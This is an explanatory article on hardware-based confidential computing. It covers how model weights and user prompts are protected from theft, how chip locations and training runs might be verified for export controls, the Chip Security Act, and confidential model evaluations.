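The premise about decryption can hold on every inference server and still fail elsewhere in the company, because engineers copy weights from the training cluster for fine-tuning and testing. A thief will target whichever copy is easiest to reach. RAND therefore also advised developers to centralise their copies and reduce the number of people with access. According to elsiejang1, security depends on the least secure chip and data centre that the developer uses.

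Hopper's unencrypted NVLink traffic is a smaller gap. A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs at least 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The GPUs mostly send each other intermediate results, so the prompts are at greater risk than the weights. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack puts 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them in a single protected domain.

If keys go only to approved code, security depends on whoever approves it. An engineer with signing rights could approve a version of the inference server that secretly saves the decrypted weights to disk. The key service would still release the key, because the CPU and GPU would accurately identify the new version in the attestation report and its hash would be on the approved list. The owner can require several people to approve each release, and have separate machines build it from the same reviewed source and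 compare the results, so a corrupt signer would need accomplices. An attacker with a stolen attestation key, like those extracted in TEE.fail, can bypass the approval process by forging the report.

The premise that approved code cannot send the weights out is the weakest of the four, because the code has to send data out. An inference server is a large program that handles input from strangers. An attacker who finds a bug that lets them run commands inside the TEE has reached the only place where the weights are decrypted, and the host's security tools cannot monitor what they do there.

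Limiting how fast data can leave makes this kind of theft much harder. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes. Copying it out would take about 11.6 days at 1 MB per second, compared with under 14 minutes over an ordinary 10-gigabit network link. The limit can still leave enough capacity for normal use, since 1 MB holds roughly 170,000 English words, enough each second for about 3,400 people receiving answers at 50 words a second. A thief who hid the weights in that traffic by using only 1% of the allowance would need more than three years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

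The limit is less effective if it applies to each server separately, because 12 compromised servers can each send a different part of the file and finish in a day. Storing each weight in half a byte also halves the time, though this usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. The limiter must be outside the software it limits, and if the machine's operator is the suspected thief, it cannot be a setting on the operator's own network equipment either. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun restricting the rate at which data leaves the systems holding its weights.

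The hardware's security depends on who has physical access to it. For a model that needs RAND's security level 4 or 5, the expected attacker is a state agency that could plausibly recruit a data-centre technician or buy an interposer. Guards, locks and inspections have to stop physical attacks, and the provider is responsible for these on a rented server. A separate RAND report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, describes facilities with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND believes such centres could be built today with proven technology, but concedes that these constraints make them unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

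Even if all four premises are true, a competitor can copy much of what a model does through distillation, which involves collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model to imitate them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Queries can also expose some of a model's weights. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that ordinary queries could recover an entire layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. Every answer in such attacks is a legitimate output of approved code, so a TEE will encrypt and deliver it.

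### What was in use by late 2026

NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal is the product aimed most directly at protecting weights. A customer that rents a "bare metal" server gets the entire machine and installs its own operating system, with no provider's hypervisor underneath. NVIDIA says that AI developers can operate and verify such a server themselves while keeping the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. This arrangement suits a developer that has tuned its whole software stack for speed and does not want to run it in a virtual machine.

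NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026, according to *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网). At the same time, NVIDIA extended its confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and eight-GPU Rubin systems. Google Cloud added support on its A4X Max machines, which use the newer GB300 version of the rack. CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale also support NVIDIA's confidential computing, but that includes containers and virtual machines as well as bare metal. The only AI developer mentioned in the report is Cohere, a Canadian company, which only plans to adopt Confidential Bare Metal. Developers can therefore buy the product, but the report gives no evidence that any leading model's weights depend on it.

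The evidence of use on customers' premises is somewhat better. NVIDIA says Dell and SpaceXAI use its confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights, and Deepgram and Fortanix use it for voice models in regulated industries. These are a vendor's success stories and give no details of how each company handles keys or limits output.

Anthropic has also hired people who build this technology. SiliconANGLE reported in May 2026 that OPAQUE, the start-up that co-hosted the June summit, had Anthropic as a customer, and by mid-October the OPAQUE team was joining Anthropic. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) calls this an acquisition. *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (三村, 2026), on a Japanese security site, reports instead that Anthropic took on the team and that OPAQUE is winding down, though both could be describing the same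 deal. According to LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026), Anthropic wants OPAQUE's technology to make the work of AI agents more secure. That aim is different from protecting Claude's weights, though the same engineers could presumably do both.

At the June summit, Jason Clinton of Anthropic argued for protecting model weights. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, Clinton said that advanced hacking ability had emerged in a frontier model as an unintended result of training it to write better code. Clinton personally estimated that an openly downloadable model would have advanced autonomous hacking ability within seven to ten months, or between January and April 2027. Clinton argued that defenders should use the most capable models before then, and that confidential computing would let a developer supply those models to trusted organisations without leaking the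 weights to adversaries.

The argument is sound for a trusted organisation whose servers might be hacked. It is weaker for an organisation with a dishonest employee, who does not need to steal the weights if they can ask the model to plan an attack. An electricity company's server room is also probably easier to enter than a large cloud provider's data centre, which makes the physical attacks a greater concern.

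### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has published the most detailed design for hiding users' prompts from the company that provides the AI. Its Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for the model on a user's phone or computer. Apple described the system in *Private Cloud Compute: A new frontier for AI privacy in the cloud* in June 2024 and first ran it on servers with Apple's own chips. In that version, the whole server is the protected environment.

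Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarise a letter from a hospital. The phone obtains a list of available servers, checks the attestation of each, and encrypts the request so that those servers can read it but the equipment relaying it cannot. One server decrypts the letter, runs the model, returns the summary and then deletes the data. Apple calls this stateless processing. The server also generates new disk-encryption keys each time it restarts, so anything left on the disk by accident becomes unreadable.

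The design also has to keep out Apple's own administrators. The servers have no remote shell, which administrators would normally use to log in and inspect a machine. They also have no general-purpose logging, because debugging logs can easily capture user data. Only logs and measurements that Apple has specified in advance can leave the servers.

Since Apple writes the software, users need some way to check Apple. Apple records the measurement of every production release in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite, and phones send data only to servers whose software is in the log. Apple also publishes the software images, the source code of some important components, and a tool for running the images on a Mac, so that outside researchers can inspect the software. It pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

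This protects against the corrupt signer better than a private list of approved code does, but mainly by deterrence. Apple gives itself up to 90 days after a release enters the log to publish the image, so a malicious release could read letters for weeks before outsiders could examine it, and they might miss a subtle back door. But Apple could not later deny having run the release, and obeying a government order to spy on its users would leave permanent evidence.

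The remaining protection is *non-targetability*, which means that an attacker should not be able to single out one person's requests without compromising the whole system. The phone leaves the user's identity out of the request, proves its right to use the service with a single-use credential that cannot be traced to the user, and sends everything through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. The equipment that suggests servers therefore cannot identify the user, so it cannot steer a particular politician's requests to a compromised machine. An attacker who controlled one server in a thousand would receive roughly one request in a thousand and could not choose whose requests those were.

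Non-targetability is a good defense against physical attacks because it greatly reduces what an attacker gains from breaking into a single server. Apple also inspects each of its own servers before issuing it a certificate, and phones will not accept a server without one. A key taken from an unrelated machine on a workbench is enough for the diversion attack on attested TLS, but it would not be enough against Apple's system.

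At its June 2026 developer conference, Apple announced that Private Cloud Compute would expand to Google Cloud, extending these protections to hardware that Apple neither makes nor houses. The expansion would use NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and models that Apple and Google built together. Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, told the June summit that the same standard could apply to other companies' confidential hardware without being lowered. The method divides control among several vendors so that users do not have to rely entirely on the hardware's supplier. Krstić also presented a scale of four levels of trustworthiness and argued that most AI services in production reach at most the first.

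Dividing control helps if one company is dishonest or gets hacked. It helps less against a shared weakness in the processors, and Google's staff now have the physical access that Apple's staff had before. It's also unclear how far the expansion had gone when the companies announced it. NVIDIA wrote that its GPUs "are now used" in Private Cloud Compute, but in the next paragraph it wrote that they "will support" Apple's models.

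### Selling privacy to businesses

Cohere made a similar promise on 16 September 2026, when it released a new version of Model Vault, a service that gives each business customer a dedicated copy of a Cohere model. The new version runs the model in a confidential virtual machine with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can read the customer's data, and it charges nothing extra for this protection. The release was well timed. According to Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had reportedly just restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed how long it keeps data.

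Cohere's customers can inspect less than Apple's users can. When a virtual machine starts, Intel's attestation service compares it with a set of expected values, and customers can check the policies with open-source tools. At launch, Cohere had not yet published the software that serves the model, but it planned to, so that auditors could confirm that the software does not log or export data. Cohere says that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner could not establish whether the system runs a new check for each request or only when the machine starts.

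The LessWrong essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027 at about 70%. It argues that the same security boundary can protect both weights and prompts, so stealing the weights would require breaking the protections around users' prompts.

The two aims conflict in one respect. AI companies catch distillation and other misuse partly by reading what users ask, and a company that cannot see prompts loses that evidence. The company can still limit output, because that only requires counting encrypted bytes. But recognising that 24,000 accounts are asking suspiciously similar questions requires some access to the questions. The company could run its misuse detector inside the TEE and release only warnings about accounts, but users would then need to inspect the detector as well, since a warning can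 reveal a lot about what a user typed.

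## Using secure hardware to verify AI rules

A cloud customer uses a TEE for protection against the company operating the machine. Some governments and policy researchers want to use similar hardware to check whether a chip's owner is obeying a rule, such as an export ban or a limit on large training runs. They call such features hardware-enabled mechanisms. Here the adversary is the owner, who can keep a chip for years and ruin a hundred others while learning how to open it. A state that owns chips may also have laboratories that can read and alter the circuits inside them. A cloud customer can partly make up for a TEE's weakness against physical attacks by choosing a provider with good physical security, but a regulator can't choose who holds the chip.

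Suppose a company may use its GPUs only in Malaysia and needs a licence for any training run above 10^26 arithmetic operations. About 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would reach that limit in a month. The regulator has to establish where the chips are, what they computed and whether the company had permission. Proof of location doesn't show what the chips computed, because a GPU in the approved building could be training an unlicensed model for a tenant abroad. Whether the company had permission depends on facts that even a perfect record of one chip's computation would not contain, such as the terms of the licence and whether the company split a large run between several sites.

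### Where a chip is

In a ping-based location check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after time t, the chip is within ct/2 of the server, where c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,500 km.

Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Light needs about 17 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out Shenzhen, but not Malaysia or Bangkok. Timing the replies to several servers narrows the area to the overlap of several circles, but each millisecond the chip spends on its signature adds 150 km to the radius of each circle. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid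 News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, a regulator can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. Timing also doesn't show who is using the chip, which matters when a company in a banned country can rent it over the internet.

The check also works only if the signing key can't leave the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could copy it to an ordinary computer in Singapore and send the GPU to Shenzhen. The computer would reply in time with a valid signature, so the speed-of-light limit would constrain the computer's location instead of the GPU's. Extracting a key built into a GPU would require a different attack from TEE.fail, but a state would have the means to look for one. An inspector visiting the Singapore site would notice that the GPU was missing, which is a good reason to combine pings with inspections.

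### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip is in. According to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report, the software times communication with NVIDIA's servers and uses the GPUs' confidential-computing features. An NVIDIA official said the software would be as accurate as other internet-based location services.

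The product, called Fleet Intelligence, is mostly for purposes unrelated to smuggling, such as warning data-centre operators about overheating, faults and idle GPUs. According to NVIDIA, it also attests the GPUs once a day or on demand. A program on the server collects measurements that the GPU has signed with its own certificate and sends them to NVIDIA's verifier, which compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A key service relies on much the same check before releasing a model's key, but Fleet Intelligence uses it to show that the GPU in the inventory is genuine and runs unaltered firmware.

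Fleet Intelligence can attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. It can monitor Hopper chips, which include the H200, a GPU the US government still allows into China case by case. NVIDIA's technical introduction to the tool doesn't describe the location check, so it is unclear whether the GPU itself signs the timed replies. If it doesn't, someone evading the check could answer from another computer without extracting any key. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) mentions only server telemetry and communication delays.

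Fleet Intelligence was optional at first. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA did not give the total number in use, so nobody outside the company can tell what share that is. NVIDIA did not give a start date for the requirement either. It will also keep inspecting customers' sites in person to check that chips are where they should be.

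### The Chip Security Act

Congress may require some form of verification. In May 2025, a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act in response to reports of chips being smuggled into China (Reuters, 2025). The original bill would have required chip makers to add location-verification technology to their products before exporting them.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. According to the provisions quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and periodic on-site audits or inventories count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, attestations (here meaning statements by the company) and pings. The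 Act requires only one mechanism, which the Commerce Department chooses. It could therefore take effect without any new function in the chip.

The deadlines also changed between the two versions. They all run from the day the Act becomes law unless the table gives another starting point.

| Step | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year |
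| Rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering to BIS | 180 days | 1 year |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Commerce requires those it finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within 2 years of finishing the assessment |

So stronger mechanisms might arrive four years after the Act, or never. Rehman, who has no legal background, suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, since an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips back into the building beforehand. The bill also lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory because a later treaty could build on it.

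The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored it, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put that in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill passing, and Newsroom America, which summarised the interview, also reported that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned, though he was still in the job in December. The claim about feasibility is still plausible, because NVIDIA had already built a tool that estimates which country a chip is in, and the bill would accept an inspection instead.

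In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), giving the last approval they needed to go into the defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). On the same day Huang acknowledged to Scott's committee that people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

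As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text for 2027, so the Act was close to becoming law but its deadlines could still change. One of the companion bills, the AI Overwatch Act, also covers Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which location checks do not address.

### Reporting and switching off

Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate. Someone would verify the licence before the chip could connect. In 2024, researchers at RAND described a related idea they called offline licensing, in which a chip would perform a set amount of work and then stop until it received a new signed licence. A government could refuse to renew the licence of a missing chip, leaving the smuggler with an unusable GPU.

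This comes close to what NVIDIA has campaigned against. In an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in way to disable chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the government a backdoor and turned out to have security flaws. He said that the phone features for tracking or wiping a lost handset were no precedent, because they are optional software that the owner controls.

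Fleet Intelligence fits that distinction fairly well. NVIDIA says the service cannot change a GPU's configuration, and customers can read the code of the program they install. However, the service is no longer optional for every customer, and the distinction hasn't reassured everyone. The Star reported that China's cybersecurity regulator had already called NVIDIA in for questioning about back doors after American politicians demanded location checks. NVIDIA denies that its chips have back doors.

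Reber's objection is much stronger against a chip that a remote party can stop than against one that only answers pings. A stolen licensing key could let an attacker withhold or forge licences for GPUs, including those used by a hospital. But reporting alone is limited because a smuggler can disconnect the GPU from the internet. The regulator then learns only that it has stopped responding, which also happens when a chip breaks.

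### What a chip computed

Yonadav Shavit proposed the best-known scheme for checking large training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind. The scheme has four steps:

1. From time to time, firmware on each chip takes a hash of the model weights in its memory and stores it where an inspector can later retrieve it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the code, the data, the settings and copies of the weights at regular intervals.
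3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the stored hashes and ask the developer to match each hash to a transcript. They rerun short stretches of the training to check that the transcript is genuine, then check whether the run was within the rules.
4. A register follows chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can collect a large number outside the system.

A hash doesn't reveal the weights, and inspectors could do the rerun in a facility that both sides trust. Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If 1% of the registered chips took part in a secret run and each stored at least one hash from it, inspectors who read 300 random chips would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of those chips. They would then find a hash that doesn't match any honest transcript from the developer.

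Current GPUs don't keep the logs that Shavit's scheme requires. An H100's attestation report, for example, contains nothing about the weights that pass through the chip's memory weeks after the report is generated. The scheme needs firmware that records those weights, tamper-proof storage for the record, and protection against owners installing older firmware. Chip makers could add some of this through updates.

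Rerunning the training is also difficult. The same calculation on two sets of GPUs can give slightly different results, because they may add numbers in a different order and round differently. Inspectors therefore have to accept a near match, and a developer could try to hide cheating within the permitted difference. Researchers have already forged transcripts that passed earlier versions of this test. The scheme was designed when most of the computing in a training run went on one long pass through text. Developers now also use much of it for reinforcement learning, in which many copies of the model generate answers and learn from their scores. Transcripts of this process are larger and harder to replay.

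*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (FlexHEG), a 2025 paper by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues, proposes putting a second processor, the guarantee processor, next to the AI chip to monitor it. Both would sit in a sealed enclosure that protects them from tampering. The guarantee processor could block work that breaks an agreed rule, such as a training run above the limit, whereas Shavit's inspectors would discover the violation afterwards. The design would be open source. It is called "flexible" because the parties could update the rules without replacing the hardware.

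FlexHEG requires much more than today's GPUs provide. The security processor in NVIDIA's GPUs checks firmware but does not supervise training. The GPU would need to be sealed, like the modules banks use to store cryptographic keys, which erase the keys when someone drills into them. A sealed GPU would also have to get rid of around a kilowatt of heat and pass very fast cables through the seal. Finally, the rules would have to be written so that a processor can apply them. A limit of 10^26 operations is feasible if the guarantee processors on thousands of chips can keep a joint count, but a processor cannot recognise from the arithmetic whether a model is being trained for cyberattacks.

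### Tampering, hidden chips and control

Verification may work even if a state laboratory can open some of the chips, which no chip maker can rule out. If each chip has its own key, a cheat who wants to falsify reports from 10,000 chips has to open all 10,000 without leaving marks that an inspector would see. One visible failure could be enough to expose the scheme, even after a thousand successes. This reasoning applies only to attacks that have to be repeated on each chip. A bug in the shared firmware, or a thief with the maker's signing key, could defeat every chip at once.

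Chips outside the register are harder to deal with, because a mechanism can't report on hardware that doesn't contain it. American prosecutors have brought cases over more than $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips that smuggling rings allegedly tried to get into China. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 GPUs, which would take about a year and a half to perform 10^26 operations if they were all H100s. That pace is somewhat reassuring, but prosecutors find only some of the smuggled chips, newer GPUs are faster, and China also makes its own AI chips. An international agreement would therefore have to cover factories in several countries, as well as the older chips already in data centres.

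The party being checked also has reason for suspicion, because whoever controls a chip's rules could use them for purposes outside the agreement. For example, a government that can stop unlicensed training could also stop an ally's training during a trade dispute, or demand telemetry that shows what a foreign company is working on. FlexHEG is meant to prevent this through an open design and a requirement that several parties approve any rule change. That would help while the parties cooperate, but if they fall out, they may be unable to agree on an urgent repair. As with Caliptra, the parties also can't easily confirm that the chips they bought match the published design.

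### Confidential tests of a model

Testing AI models is an easier task for the same hardware, because both sides usually want others to believe the result. An evaluator who tests a model over the developer's ordinary service has to send the developer the test questions. The developer could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then mean little. If the evaluator runs the test on its own machines instead, the developer has to hand over the model's weights.

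In 2026 Google DeepMind tested a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks, the Confidential Computing Consortium reported in August. Google DeepMind's partners in the pilot were Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the privacy-software non-profit OpenMined, the auditing institute AVERI and the benchmark organisation MLCommons. The consortium described the pilot as "double-blind", meaning that Google DeepMind did not have to hand over the model's weights and the testers did not have to show the company their questions.

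In a typical design for such a test, each side encrypts its part and releases the key only to a TEE running code that both have inspected. The TEE outputs only the agreed results. Attestation can tie the score to hashes of the model and the benchmark, but it cannot show that the public is using the same model unless the public service attests to the same hash. The consortium's brief notice did not include the scores or identify the hardware, so the pilot shows that these organisations will cooperate on such a test but is little evidence of how well the protection works. The operator of the machines could still attack them physically. A company would risk a lot by doing that to steal some test questions, but a state might accept the risk to hide a military training run.

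### The consortium's part

The consortium's members make most of the components for these ideas, including the processors, the GPUs and the verifiers that check the chips' reports, but the consortium itself is only slightly involved. In its May 2026 newsletter, executive director Mike Bursell reported on a workshop in San Francisco on verifying AI development. He wrote that confidential computing and other techniques could help people audit AI at various points in its development, as well as secure it. He expected interest to grow as the consortium worked with regulators.

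The board's four priorities include work with regulators but not treaty verification. Shavit's scheme and FlexHEG came from researchers outside the consortium, and the Chip Security Act came from Congress. A TEE can meet the consortium's definition without resisting attacks by an owner with a laboratory, so a government that wants chips for verifying a treaty will have to ask the consortium's members for stronger protection than the definition requires.
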